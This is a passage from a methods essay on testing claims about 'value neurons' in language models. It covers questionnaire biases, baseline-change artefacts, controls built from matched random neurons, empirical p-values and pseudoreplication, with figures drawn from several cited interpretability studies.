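The size of the effect rules out random answering as the main explanation, at least in Qwen2.5-7B. Adding the prompted vectors at a strength of 5 raised the average target score from 2.92 to 5.76, whereas completely random answers would have raised it only to 3.5. But a model that answered "very much like me" to every portrait would score even higher. Checking the scores of the other nine values under the same edit would test for this. The free-form scores also rose, which is some evidence against it, because a preference for one label does not make written advice more caring.

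The arithmetic of the correlation can also make it negative. The baseline enters the calculation twice, once as itself and once, with a minus sign, inside the change. Medical researchers face the same problem when they ask whether stroke patients with worse impairment recover more. Goldsmith, Kitago and colleagues (2022), in *Arguments for the biological and predictive relevance of the proportional recovery rule*, give the general formula. If r is the correlation between the scores before and after, and s is the standard deviation after divided by the one before, then:

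correlation of baseline and change = (sr − 1) / √(1 + s² − 2sr)

When the two sets of scores are unrelated but equally spread out (r = 0, s = 1), this gives −0.71. Both of Han and colleagues' correlations are close to that number. Their closeness doesn't make them artefacts, because the expected value depends on r and s. With r = 0.9 and equal spread, it is only −0.22. But a standard p-value tests the correlation against zero, which is the wrong comparison.

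Measurement error makes the correlation more negative still. If the wording of a portrait happens to push a baseline score up, and the edit removes that quirk, the score falls even though the value is unchanged. Chiolero, Paradis and colleagues (2013), in *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable*, compared several remedies on simulated data:

- Measure the baseline twice and correlate the change with the measurement that was not used to calculate it. This avoids the shared error but tends to underestimate the relationship.
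- Correlate the change with the average of the scores before and after, which is Oldham's method. The result is zero when the two sets of scores are equally spread out. Both damage and ceilings compress the scores, so the method cannot tell them apart.
- Correct the slope with Blomqvist's formula, (b + k)/(1 − k), where b is the observed slope and k is the share of the baseline variance that comes from measurement error. With b = −0.5 and k = 0.2, the corrected slope is −0.375. This was accurate in the simulations, provided k was known.

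Researchers can easily measure a second baseline for a language model. They can calculate the change from one set of paraphrased portraits and take the baseline from another.

Researchers can distinguish damage from the limits of the scale by testing both amplification and silencing. If the limits of the scale cause the pattern, the line relating change in score to original score should cross zero near 6 when they amplify the neurons and near 1 when they silence them. If random answering causes it, the line should cross zero near 3.5 in both tests.

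### Preferred labels and positions

Damage can also leave a model with a preference for certain answers. Even unedited models have such preferences, and an edit can strengthen them.

The simplest bias is a preference for a position in the list of options. *STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 model configurations on 5,144 situations, partly by having them choose between two responses. The order of the options affected the choices in all 18 configurations that gave enough valid answers. Ten favoured the first option and eight the second, by up to 16 percentage points.

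Rating scales have the same problem. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality. Minor rephrasing changed few answers, but reversing the order of the options changed many. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B were particularly inconsistent, and much of the work on value neurons uses them.

*AuAu* (2026), a test of authoritarian attitudes, found much less sensitivity to option order. Reversing the options changed the average score by only 0.03 points, and scores in the two orders correlated at 0.93 across models. The models tested include Grok 4.1 and Gemini 3, which are far more capable than those in most neuron studies, so the results may not conflict.

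The fix is to present every portrait with the labels in both orders, as *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) does with the PVQ-40. A model that always picks the first label then scores 6 in one order and 1 in the other, which averages to 3.5. The empty answers still pull scores toward the middle, but c is now known. The gap between the scores in the two orders is also worth reporting because it directly measures the position preference.

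Presenting the answer options in both orders does not correct for a preference for what a label says. A model that agrees with everything will pick "very much like me" wherever it appears. To detect this, psychologists use reversed items, which describe the opposite of the trait. The PVQ has none, so agreeing with every item raises the scores for all ten values.

*Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026) shows how to separate a trait from a response bias. It models the average on ordinary items as trait + bias, and the average on reversed items as (2 × midpoint − trait) + bias. Half the sum of the two averages, minus the midpoint, gives the bias. Half their difference (ordinary minus reversed), plus the midpoint, gives the trait. Suppose a model gives a 5 to a portrait of someone who cares for friends and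 a 4 to one of someone who doesn't. The PVQ's midpoint is 3.5, so the bias is +1 and the trait is 4, rather than the 5 that the ordinary portrait alone would give.

Meyer and colleagues applied this to 56 models and 20,993 people who had answered a 300-item personality questionnaire. People who scored high on the ordinary items tended to score low on the reversed ones, with correlations between −0.69 and −0.82 for the five traits. Among the models, the correlations were positive, between 0.61 and 0.81. Response bias accounted for 81–90% of the variation between models and 9–16% of the variation between people. Five models, including Llama-3.2-1B and Ministral-8B, gave the same number to every item.

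These figures concern personality and differences between models, so they do not show how much of an edit's effect on a value is bias. The models' answers were highly consistent on questionnaires with few or no reversed items, with a Cronbach's alpha (a standard measure of reliability) of 0.85 to 0.96, but this consistency disappeared on balanced questionnaires. A high alpha on the PVQ is therefore weak evidence that the questionnaire measures a value in a language model.

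Reversed items need careful wording, because a model can also be biased toward a particular word. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, asked five models questions about legal texts. On 3,394 English questions, Llama-3.1-8B answered "no" 1,115 times when asked whether it agreed with a statement. When asked whether it disagreed, it answered "no" 1,390 times, but a consistent model would have done so 2,279 times. Describing a person with opposite priorities is therefore better than inserting "not" into the original portrait.

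*GYROval* (2026) cites earlier survey research in which models' choices moved toward uniformly random answers after adjustment for order and label biases.

### Missing answers, probabilities and centred scores

A damaged model may refuse to answer or write something not on the scale. If researchers drop those answers, the average can change even if the remaining ratings stay the same. For example, if a model rates the three caring portraits 6, 5 and 4, and after the edit fails to answer the last one, its benevolence score rises from 5.0 to 5.5.

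Asking again until the model gives a valid answer reduces missing data, but it can hide the damage. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) allows up to ten attempts before manual inspection of the reply. It reports 26 excluded answers against 360,009 valid ones, so missing data hardly matter there. For an edited model, the number of attempts is as important as the number of missing answers. With up to ten attempts per portrait, a model that produces a valid label only a third of the time would still complete about 98% of the questionnaire.

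Chetvergov and colleagues treat invalid answers as missing and require at least 80% valid coverage in each of their four sets of situations. When they tested whether ratings predict choices, 18 of the 35 configurations lacked usable data. A neuron study can report the share of answers missing for each value before and after the edit, then recalculate the scores twice, setting every missing answer first to 1 and then to 6. In the example above, this gives a range of 4.0 to 5.67, which is too wide to support any conclusion about benevolence.

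The model's probabilities for all six labels give more information than a single answer, and *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) uses them to score models. Suppose the unchanged model gives "like me" 60% and "very much like me" 40%, for an expected score of 5.4. If random answering replaces 40% of this distribution, the expected score falls to 4.64 and each of the four lowest labels receives about 7%. A real but modest decline in benevolence could produce the same 4.64 with 64% on "like me" and 36% on "moderately like me", and nothing on the labels that deny any similarity. Researchers can distinguish the two cases by looking at the full distribution. The total probability on the six labels also shows how often the model would write something else. The first token's probabilities don't always match the answer the model would write, so researchers should check them against a sample of written answers.

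Centring removes a shift that is common to all the ratings. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), a study of how conversations with language models affect people's values, notes that in the extreme case, someone who rates every item 5 has the same priorities as someone who rates every item 3.

Centring still does not remove compression. If the unchanged model's average rating is M, damage changes a centred score from v − M to (1 − L)(v − M). With M = 4.2 and L = 0.4, benevolence goes from +1.2 to +0.72 and power from −2.0 to −1.2. The centred scores no longer depend on c, but benevolence still appears to have lost importance. Centring also links the values to one another. If benevolence alone rises by one point and all ten values have equal weight, the average rises by 0.1, and the other nine centred scores each fall by 0.1. The results should therefore show raw and centred scores side by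 side.

### Do ratings, choices and free text agree?

All of these repairs still rely on the questionnaire. A stricter check is to measure the value in another format, but results often differ between formats even for unedited models.

Chetvergov and colleagues gave models the same situations in three formats. The models rated each possible response separately, chose between responses presented in both orders, and wrote their own answers. Seventeen configurations had enough data to compare the formats. Typically, a model chose the response it had rated higher about 73% of the time, counting ties as half. The median correlation between rankings of the ten values was 0.73 for ratings and choices, 0.50 for choices and free text, and 0.43 for ratings and free text. The PVQ-40 had almost no correlation with the free text (0.04 across 14 configurations). The scoring may partly explain the weak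 correlations with free text, because the main classifier found no value in nearly half of the written answers.

Scores can differ systematically between formats. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compared PVQ-40 profiles with answers to concrete dilemmas in ten recent models. Relative to the other values, benevolence and tradition scored higher in the dilemmas than on the PVQ-40 in all ten models, while conformity and power scored lower in nine of them. A neuron study should therefore compare the edited and unedited model within each format, and never compare one model's questionnaire answers with another's free text.

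Self-reports are also poor at predicting which models behave in a given way. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 items about behaviour specific to language models, such as refusing too often. On average, the models' self-reports correlated at only 0.09 with human ratings of what the models wrote. Jung and colleagues found that sexism and racism scores sometimes correlated negatively with sexist or racist behaviour in practical tasks.

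In one exception, *Emotional Labor Strategy Preferences in LLM Personas* (2026) replaced a three-way choice with ratings for 50 fictional characters played by GPT-5.4, and every significant relationship between personality and strategy kept its direction. The characters gave the model an explicit personality to express, which may explain why the directions matched across formats.

Most of this evidence compares different models, whereas a neuron study compares one model with an edited copy of itself. A questionnaire could be useless for ranking models and still register a change within one. Han and colleagues' evidence is more direct but mixed. In Qwen2.5-7B, value vectors raised both questionnaire and free-form scores in all five languages. In Llama-3.1-8B at a strength of 4, the prompted vectors lowered the Chinese questionnaire score by 1.71 points but raised the free-form score by 0.52.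 In Korean, the changes were −1.10 and +0.73. At half that strength, both scores rose in both languages. The stronger edit probably disrupted the rating task while the model's writing still expressed the value. A researcher who used only the questionnaire would have concluded that the vectors suppress the values they are supposed to promote.

### What should survive rewording

Small changes in wording can move scores about as much as an intervention does. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) found that PVQ-40 scores varied by 9.3% across prompt wordings, compared with 1.7% to 2.5% for tasks based on concrete scenarios. In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), paraphrasing a political questionnaire in English moved four models by 0.9 to 2.5 points on an economic scale from −10 to 10. Han and colleagues reduce this noise by averaging over three prompt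 templates. Separate results for each template would show whether the effect depends on one of them.

Paraphrases of a survey question have to fit its answer scale. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) includes the answer options in the prompt that generates the paraphrases, then uses a model to check whether the options still make sense. Without the options, GPT-5.6 Sol misread an incomplete survey question and wrote five versions that didn't fit the original scale.

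Paraphrases that keep the direction of a question are a fairly weak test. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) measured how readily 16 models choose to act. Under five such paraphrases, the measure stayed positive in at least 15 models. When the question asked about the opposite, only seven models kept the same sign under all three wordings.

The table shows what different explanations predict after an edit. Before the edit, the model scores 5 on portraits about caring for friends and 2 on reversed ones.

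| Version | Benevolence fell | Prefers "not like me" labels | Prefers the last label listed | Rates at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original portrait, labels from high to low | Lower | Lower | Lower | Lower |
| Paraphrased portrait | Lower | Lower | Lower | Lower |
| Labels from low to high | Lower | Lower | Higher | Lower |
| Reversed portrait | Higher | Lower | Lower | Higher |
| Free-form advice | Less caring | No change | No change | No change, if the model still writes normally |

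Paraphrasing alone doesn't separate any of these explanations. Reversing the labels exposes a position preference, and reversing the portraits exposes a preference for certain labels. But random rating has the same effect on the benevolence score as a real loss of benevolence in every version of the questionnaire. The two differ in the free-form advice and in their effect on other values, since random rating would also raise a low power score.

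A specific effect should therefore depart from the damage line in the same direction under each wording and label order. It should also appear in free text, though not necessarily at the same size. The mixture model applies to free text too, with c as the score the judge gives to irrelevant replies. If a damaged model rambles and the judge gives those replies a middling score, benevolence will appear to fall in free text as well, so the other values also need to be scored there.

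## Comparison with randomly chosen neurons

The mixture model describes how scores change once a share L of the answers no longer depends on the portraits, but it does not predict L for a particular edit. Researchers can roughly estimate L by repeating the edit on randomly chosen neurons.

This comparison tests whether the score moves simply because this many neurons were changed this strongly, regardless of which ones. A candidate set that moves the score more than random neurons do could still be involved in something other than benevolence, such as reading the rating scale.

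### What to match

Comparing a candidate neuron with a random one is fair only if the edit changes both by about the same amount. Silencing a neuron removes its contribution from the residual stream, and the length of that contribution is the size of the neuron's activation times the norm of its output vector. A candidate with an activation of 4 and an output norm of 1.5 contributes a vector of length 6. A random neuron with the same norm but an activation of 0.1 contributes a vector of length 0.15, so silencing it makes a change one-fortieth as large.

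Each property that researchers leave unmatched allows a different false conclusion:

| Property | Example of a mismatch | False conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 500 candidates against 50 random neurons | The candidates matter for benevolence, when silencing any 500 neurons would lower the score |
| Layer | Candidates from layer 15 against random neurons from all 32 layers | Benevolence depends on these neurons, when any edit to layer 15 shifts the ratings |
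| Module | MLP neurons against units in the attention part | These MLP neurons are special, when MLP neurons in general have larger effects |
| Typical activation | Candidates that are active on every portrait against neurons close to zero | The candidates carry the value, when silencing any active neuron would do the same |
| Output norm | Candidates with long output vectors against neurons with short ones | The candidates carry the value, when any neuron with a large output would move the score |
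| Editing rule | Silenced candidates against random neurons amplified by 6% | The choice of neurons matters, when the kind of edit explains the difference |

Value neurons and randomly chosen neurons can come from different layers, which could bias the comparison. In Llama-3.1-8B, Su and colleagues found most of their value neurons in the middle layers, around layer 15, whereas most neurons drawn from the whole model would lie elsewhere. The direction of the bias isn't obvious. Yang and colleagues avoid the final layers because editing them often makes the text less fluent, so a random set that includes those layers could do more damage than the candidate value neurons and hide a real effect.

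The right measure of activation is its average size for zero ablation, and how much it varies from portrait to portrait for mean ablation and resampling.

Researchers can easily build a matched random set. For each candidate, they take the 50 other neurons in its layer whose contributions on the questionnaire prompts are closest in length to the candidate's, and draw one at random. If a candidate's contribution is so large that no other neuron in the layer comes close, it has no fair match. Such cases are worth reporting because the candidate's effect may come only from the size of its contribution.

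### The random comparisons for ValueLocate and NeVA

Su and colleagues compared neurons selected by ValueLocate with random neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen2-0.5B and gemma-2-9B. For each higher-order value, they edited 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 of the selected neurons, with γ set to 2, and then edited equal numbers of random neurons in the same way. They averaged each G-EVAL score, on a scale from 1 to 5, over ten runs of the judge. The score rose consistently as they edited more of the selected neurons, but it did not change substantially with any number of random neurons. The contrast was similar when they varied γ instead.

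They plot these results without listing the scores, and they call the rise significant without naming a test. They also do not say whether the random neurons came from the same layers as the selected ones, whether the two groups had similar activations or output norms, or how many random sets they drew.

Su and colleagues also do not say how strongly they edited the random neurons. ValueLocate's formula leaves neurons with a δ between −3% and 3% unchanged, and more than 99.6% of the neurons in Llama-3.1-8B fall in that range. Applied literally, the formula would change on average fewer than 0.2 neurons in a random set of 50, so the random baseline would effectively be the unedited model. Su and colleagues probably assigned the random neurons some other δ or treated them like the selected ones.

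The answer could make a large difference. Suppose that 25 of the 50 selected neurons support the value and 25 oppose it, that every activation is 2, and that the supporting neurons are at the 3% threshold. Silencing changes each opposing neuron by 2, and amplifying changes each supporting neuron by 0.12, for a total change of 53. If the 50 random neurons were only amplified, at the threshold rate, their total change would be 6, so the edit to the selected neurons would be almost nine times as large.

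NeVA's comparison involves far more neurons. With the usual settings in Llama-3-8B, the method edits 3% of the neurons in up to 16 layers, or about 6,900 neurons. Yang and colleagues measured its effect by the share of answers that GPT-4.1-mini judged to favour the target value, counting balanced answers as failures. For achievement, this share rose from 6% in the unedited model to 52%. When they applied the same procedure to an equal number of random neurons, results for the ten values stayed close to those of the unedited model. They do not say whether the random neurons came from the same layers, or how many random sets they drew.

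This is good evidence that rescaling an arbitrary set of 6,900 activations will not make a model favour achievement, but few people would expect it to. Damage makes answers less coherent, which gives a judge no reason to see a preference for success, so it is unlikely to move a score that starts at 6% by much. Random neurons provide a more demanding test when damage would push the score in the same direction as the claimed effect, as it would when researchers silence neurons for a value with a high questionnaire score.

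The edits to the two groups of neurons also pushed the model toward the value by different amounts, even though they used the same formula. The formula moves the residual stream along the probe direction W by an amount that depends on each neuron's cosine with W, and NeVA selects the neurons with the largest absolute cosines. If all the output vectors in Llama-3-8B pointed in random directions, the selected 3% would have an average absolute cosine of about 0.040, compared with 0.012 for neurons drawn at random. Other things being equal, editing the randomly drawn neurons would then move the residual stream only about a third as far along W.

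A fairer test would edit three times as many random neurons, so that both groups moved the stream equally far along W. If both groups then changed the answers equally, the movement along W would explain the effect, and the selected neurons would only be a way to produce that movement with fewer edits.

### One neuron that changes a model's favourite number

A better-documented comparison with random neurons comes from a study of a simpler preference. When asked for a number between 1 and 30, models strongly favour some numbers, although every whole number in the range is a valid answer. Huang and Liu (2026), in *When Every Choice Is Correct*, studied this preference in three Qwen3 models with 4 or 8 billion parameters. As with values, a changed answer is not a mistake, but here it is easy to check whether the model still does the task by seeing whether its reply is a number in the range.

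They chose one MLP neuron in each model. For the first model, Qwen3-4B, they scored neurons in the last quarter of the layers by their estimated influence on the number, kept 20, and silenced each one separately. They discarded neurons whose silencing changed the model's usual answer for three other ranges. From the rest, they chose the neuron whose silencing most increased the probability of 17 when the range was 1 to 40.

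They then tested the neurons on 20 new wordings of the request, of which 16, 17 and 20 met their conditions in the three models. The model gave 32 replies to each wording. Setting the one neuron to zero had these effects on the share of replies that were 17:

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2% | 77% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 0% | 69% |
| Qwen3-8B | 15% | 95% |

Huang and Liu tested 100 random neurons with matching output norms. The largest increase any of them produced in the probability of 17 was 0.003, 0.000 and 0.001 in the three models. Using the largest of 100 is fair because the chosen neuron was itself the best of a group of finalists. In the new wordings, Huang and Liu kept the range of 1 to 40 used for selection, so the test shows that the effect carries over to other phrasings, but not whether it carries over to other ranges.

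Huang and Liu point out that giving a random neuron the same norm as the chosen one does not ensure that silencing it removes as much, because a neuron's contribution also depends on its activation. On one prompt in Qwen3-4B, the chosen neuron had an activation of −9.86. A random neuron with the same norm and an activation close to zero would contribute almost nothing, so we would not expect silencing it to change the answer.

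A later experiment on the same model corrected for this by using one random neuron from the same layer as a control and scaling its edit to change the residual stream by the same length as the edit to the chosen neuron. The experiment measured the log-odds of 17 against 23 on 18 prompts, in nats (the unit of natural logarithms). On the 12 older prompts, the chosen neuron moved the log-odds by 0.636 nats on average and the control by 0.060. On the six newer prompts, the figures were 0.533 and 0.065. The chosen neuron's effect was eight to eleven times as large as the control's even with edits of equal size, but the experiment used only one control neuron.

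Huang and Liu had predicted which way each of 36 doses of the chosen neuron would move the odds. That control neuron moved the odds in the predicted direction on 20 of its own 36 doses. A study that recorded only the direction of each change could have counted many of these as successes.

The chosen neuron's advantage also depended on the kind of edit. When Huang and Liu replaced its activation with the one from a request for a uniformly random number, the model's answers barely moved toward those it gives to such a request. On a scale where 1 means matching those answers exactly, the average shift was 0.017 or less in all three models. Sixteen matched control neurons had comparably small effects. Silencing the neuron clearly has a larger effect than silencing random neurons, but there is little evidence that the neuron explains why the model answers the two requests differently. A value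 neuron could show the same pattern, so researchers who resample activations between portraits need to repeat the comparison with random neurons using that edit.

### Why random neurons are weak opponents

A comparison with random neurons is easy to pass because a model depends much more on some neurons than on others. In *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for the neurons that are most active across four tasks: general knowledge, mathematics, programming and arithmetic in other languages. They call the most important of these keystone neurons. They count each row or column of any weight matrix as a neuron, including the attention matrices, so Llama-3.1-8B has 1,245,184 neurons. They found 90 keystone neurons in the instruction-tuned version.

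The researchers silenced either the keystone neurons or randomly chosen ones, then measured accuracy on four benchmarks, including MMLU (a multiple-choice test of school and professional knowledge) and MATH500 (a set of competition math problems). They also measured perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts ordinary text better.

| Neurons silenced | MMLU | MATH500 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
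| None | 71.3% | 49.6% | 12 |
| 90 keystone neurons | 0% | 0% | 522 |
| 90 random neurons | 70.6% | 48.6% | 12 |
| 1,408 random neurons | 70.5% | 47.8% | 12 |
| 14,272 random neurons | 49.7% | 13.0% | 19 |
| 144,064 random neurons | 0% | 0% | 7,910 |

It took about 1,600 times as many random neurons as keystone neurons to bring all the benchmark scores to zero.

Suppose a faulty selection method labeled these 90 keystone neurons as the benevolence neurons. With them silenced, the model can no longer answer multiple-choice questions, so it is unlikely to rate portraits sensibly. If it rated them at random, a benevolence score of 5.4 would fall to 3.5, while silencing 90 random neurons would probably leave the score almost unchanged. Silencing the keystone neurons would then lower the score by nearly two points more than silencing random ones, even though the keystone neurons have nothing to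 do with benevolence. Drawing more random sets would not reveal the problem, because a random set of 50 would contain any keystone neurons only about 0.4% of the time.

Ji and colleagues also ran several stricter controls. When they drew all the random neurons from one type of matrix at a time, Llama's accuracy on MMLU stayed between 70.2% and 71.8%, so the type of matrix does not explain the collapse. But silencing neurons with large weight norms reduced Llama's accuracy on MATH500 to 29.5%. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it reduced accuracy from 74.8% to 10.8%, whereas silencing the same number of random neurons reduced it only to 68.8%. Researchers who don't match output norms could therefore mistake a general effect of silencing large neurons for an effect of the value.

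In their same-layer control, they replaced each keystone neuron with a random neuron from the same layer and matrix, and the model collapsed again. Because this procedure also removes the keystone neurons, it shows only that ordinary neurons cannot substitute for them. Value studies need a control that silences random neurons in those layers and leaves the keystone neurons alone.

The difference between chosen and random neurons can be even larger. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) added noise to a model's input, ranked neurons by how much their activations changed, and silenced them from the top of the list until perplexity had risen at least tenfold. Across 21 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, this took between 3 and 45 neurons. In Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, silencing three raised perplexity from 10 to about 22,000. When they silenced up to 1,000 random neurons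 in three models of about 70 billion parameters, perplexity rose only gradually. They too define neurons broadly, and most of the critical neurons were in the matrix that produces the MLP's output.

These critical neurons mattered mainly in combination. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Qin and colleagues identified four and tested every subset. Silencing any three raised perplexity from 18 to no more than 25, but silencing all four raised it to about 1.6 million. A random set is extremely unlikely to include all four, but a set selected for some shared property might. Comparing candidates with random neurons one at a time would also miss such a group.

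Neurons chosen by a different method are a harder test than random ones. Su and colleagues compared ValueLocate with three existing methods for finding neurons linked to facts, questions or tasks. Using their own questions, they edited each method's neurons in Llama-3.1-8B first toward and then against each of four higher-order values. On average, the judge's scores for the two edits differed by 2.5 points with ValueLocate's neurons and by 1.8 to 2.1 points with those of the other methods. Methods not designed to find value neurons thus produced about three-quarters or more of ValueLocate's effect. The other methods may have found many of the same neurons, and Su and colleagues do not say whether they edited the same number for each method. Even so, ValueLocate's lead over these methods is much smaller than its lead over random neurons appears to be. An even stricter control would use neurons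 that matter as much for the task as the candidates but lack their value content.

Another useful comparison is with the neurons that a method ranks last. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, made this comparison in M-BERT, an earlier multilingual model. They used three methods to rank the 768 numbers in a word's internal representation by their relevance to a grammatical property, such as verb tense. They then set the numbers to zero from the top of the ranking down, from the bottom up or in random order. A successful edit would change only the property, for example by turning "makes" into "made".

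When Antverg and Belinkov zeroed neurons, the model's predictions rarely changed as intended, and in some cases zeroing worked better when they started with the neurons ranked least relevant. The rankings still contained useful information, because when they instead moved the neurons' values toward their averages for the other form of the word, starting from the top of the ranking was always more effective than starting from the bottom or using a random order. For the gender of Spanish words, editing 50 neurons in an early layer this way produced the intended change in 37% of predictions, compared with 0% for zeroing.

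Unequal edit sizes may explain part of this reversal. One of the three methods ranks the numbers by how far their averages differ between word forms, and the successful edit moves each number in proportion to that difference, so it hardly moved the lowest-ranked numbers. A comparison with a reversed ranking needs to match edit sizes, just as a comparison with a random set does.

### How many random sets to draw

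Suppose researchers draw n matched random sets, and b of them change the score at least as much as the candidates do. The empirical p-value is:

p = (1 + b) / (1 + n)

The 1 in the numerator and denominator counts the candidate set itself. If the candidate set is no different from the random sets, it is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all n + 1 sets, and p is the chance that it ranks at least as high as it did. For example, if 3 of 99 random sets lower the benevolence score at least as much as the candidate set does, p is 4/100, or 0.04.

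The number of draws sets a limit on how small p can be:

| Random sets | Smallest possible p |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.09 |
| 19 | 0.05 |
| 99 | 0.01 |
| 199 | 0.005 |

A single random set cannot provide statistical evidence of this kind, however large the difference. With ten sets, p cannot reach the usual threshold of 0.05. A study that tests ten values and divides the threshold by ten to correct for multiple testing needs at least 199 sets per value. With the 100 random neurons that Huang and Liu tested, the smallest possible p is 1/101, or just under 0.01.

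Researchers should also decide in advance which changes count as extreme. Silencing might raise or lower a score, so if either result would interest them, they should count random sets that move the score at least as far, in either direction, as silencing the value neurons does.

Running this many random sets is practical for models of the size used in value studies. Yang and colleagues report that NeVA processes 50 prompts in about 5 seconds on one graphics processor. At that speed, running 99 random sets for each of ten values, with 100 questions per value, would take less than three hours, plus the time and cost of the judge. Running 99 sets on the 40 portraits of the PVQ-40, with three prompt templates, would take about 20 minutes and require no judge.

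Many studies summarise the random sets by their mean and standard deviation, which can mislead when a few neurons have very large effects. For example, if nine of ten random sets lower the benevolence score by 0.02 and the tenth, which includes a critical neuron, lowers it by 1.9, the mean fall is 0.21, even though no set had an effect near that size. If the candidate neurons lower the score by 1.0, the empirical p-value is 2/11, or 0.18. Plotting every random set would be better, because readers could see both the usual effect and the exceptions.

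Such exceptions may not be rare. When Ji and colleagues silenced 126 random neurons in Qwen3-8B, accuracy on MMLU was unchanged, but accuracy on MATH500 fell from 94.2% to 63.8%. The random set may have included neurons that matter for mathematics, or perhaps long solutions are sensitive to small disturbances of any kind. Repeating the test with other random sets would help distinguish these explanations.

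The p-value also depends on how the random sets are matched to the candidates. If the random sets come from all layers while the candidates come from layer 15, a p-value of 0.01 shows only that the candidates are unusual among neurons in general, and they might still be typical of layer 15.

### Neuron sets are the unit of replication

Asking more questions does not make up for testing too few random sets. If researchers silence one random set and give the model 40 portraits, each in three wordings, they get 120 answers. They can then estimate the effect of that one set precisely, but they learn almost nothing about how much another random set would have changed the score. Treating the answers as 120 independent tests of randomly chosen neurons is an error called pseudoreplication.

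The arithmetic is simple. Let the true effects of different random sets have a standard deviation of s, and let individual answers vary around their set's effect with a standard deviation of e. With k sets and q questions per set, the standard error of the estimated average effect is:

√(s²/k + e²/(kq))

If s = 0.3 and e = 1, one random set of neurons tested on 40 questions gives a standard error of 0.34. Increasing the number of questions to 4,000 reduces it only to 0.30, because the s² term does not shrink. Testing twenty sets on 40 questions each reduces it to 0.08.

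Huang and Liu's matched control neuron shows how misleading it can be to treat prompts as independent replications. They drew this neuron at random, yet it increased the odds of 17 against 15 on all 18 prompts, by 0.074 nats on average. A sign test that treated the prompts as independent would give a p-value of about 0.000008. This neuron's effect is evidently consistent across similar prompts, but many neurons may have small, consistent effects of this kind. The chosen neuron lowered the same odds on all 18 prompts, by 0.284 nats on average. To judge whether that is unusual, researchers would need the average effects of many control neurons.

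The same distinction applies to the ten runs of G-EVAL in Su and colleagues' study. Averaging the runs reduces noise from the judge. But if the study used only one random set of neurons of each size, each comparison still depends on a single random set, however many times G-EVAL is run.

A result based on three portraits may not extend to other situations that involve benevolence, and testing whether it does requires more questions. A good design therefore varies both the questions and the randomly chosen neuron sets, and ranks the sets by their average change across questions.

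The candidates are usually a single set too, so a low p-value supports a claim about that set but not about the method that selected it. To test the method, researchers can repeat the selection on separate texts and compare each resulting set with its own matched random sets. Ji and colleagues took the first of these steps for keystone neurons, repeating their search with five non-overlapping groups of prompts. The resulting sets in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct overlapped by 97% on average.

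## Testing whether the effect depends on value content

Candidate neurons can change a score much more than any random set does and still carry no information about the subject of the questions. Yavuz found such a set in an experiment on capital cities, where the relevant content is easy to specify.

### Twelve neurons for every capital city

Yavuz asked Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, ten questions about capitals, each with two labelled options such as "A. Paris" and "B. Stockholm". Yavuz measured the margin, the model's score for the correct letter minus its score for the other. Yavuz then selected 12 neurons from two layers by the measured or estimated effect of silencing each one, and replaced their activations in several ways.

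| Edit | Fall in the margin |
|---|---|
| Set the 12 neurons to zero | 27% |
| Give them their activations from another capital question with the same correct letter | 0% |
| Give them their activations from a capital question with the other correct letter | −1% (a slight rise) |
| Give them their average over other capital questions | 0% |
| Set 12 random neurons from the same layers to zero | 0% |

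The activations have a typical size of 2.53 but usually differ from their average over the other questions by only 0.12, so a borrowed activation is almost the same as the original. Silencing the neurons therefore mainly removes a constant. The model needs this constant to answer well, but the constant doesn't indicate whether the answer is Paris or Stockholm, or even A or B.

A constant could affect the margin if later layers multiply the evidence for the correct letter by a factor that depends on that constant. If the factor is 1 when the neurons are active and 0.73 when they are silenced, silencing them cuts the margin by 27% on every question, whichever city is correct. Yavuz did not test this mechanism, but it fits the results.

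The neurons also pass other common checks. Their effects add up almost perfectly and carry over to reworded questions. Silencing them also cut the margin by 24% on ten new capital questions. Although success on new questions usually counts in favour of a set of neurons, this result should have raised suspicion, because neurons that carry information about Paris should matter less when the question is about Stockholm.

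All the borrowed activations came from capital questions in the same format. The neurons might still carry something these questions share, such as the topic of capitals or the need to answer with a letter. Borrowing an activation can only reveal information that differs between the two prompts, so the choice of the second prompt determines what the test can detect.

Yavuz's two-step questions, such as the one that leads from *The Lion King* to Simba and then to Scar, gave a different result. In Qwen3-1.7B, silencing 12 neurons chosen for each question lowered the margin by 131%, enough to make the model prefer the wrong answer. Replacing their activations with those from an unrelated two-step question lowered it by 137%. The activations of these neurons therefore differ between questions, and the model relies on the difference.

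Borrowed activations can have a large effect even when their content is irrelevant. For another set of neurons, Yavuz borrowed activations from the matching first-step question, whose answer is Simba. This lowered the margin by 152% to 189% in three models. But activations from a question unrelated to Simba also lowered it by 85% to 92%. Roughly half of the effect may therefore come from disrupting the correct answer rather than supplying the alternative. Similarly, replacing a benevolence portrait's activations with those from a power portrait could lower the rating simply because the borrowed activations don't fit the rest of the prompt.

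### Neutral text as the only control

Work on moral neurons shows what happens when researchers compare value content only with text that has none. *Mapping Moral Reasoning Circuits* (Schacht and Lanquillon, 2025) used 240 pairs of moral and immoral statements about care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. In one pair, the moral statement is that people should always help a stranger in distress, and the immoral one is that ignoring the stranger is acceptable.

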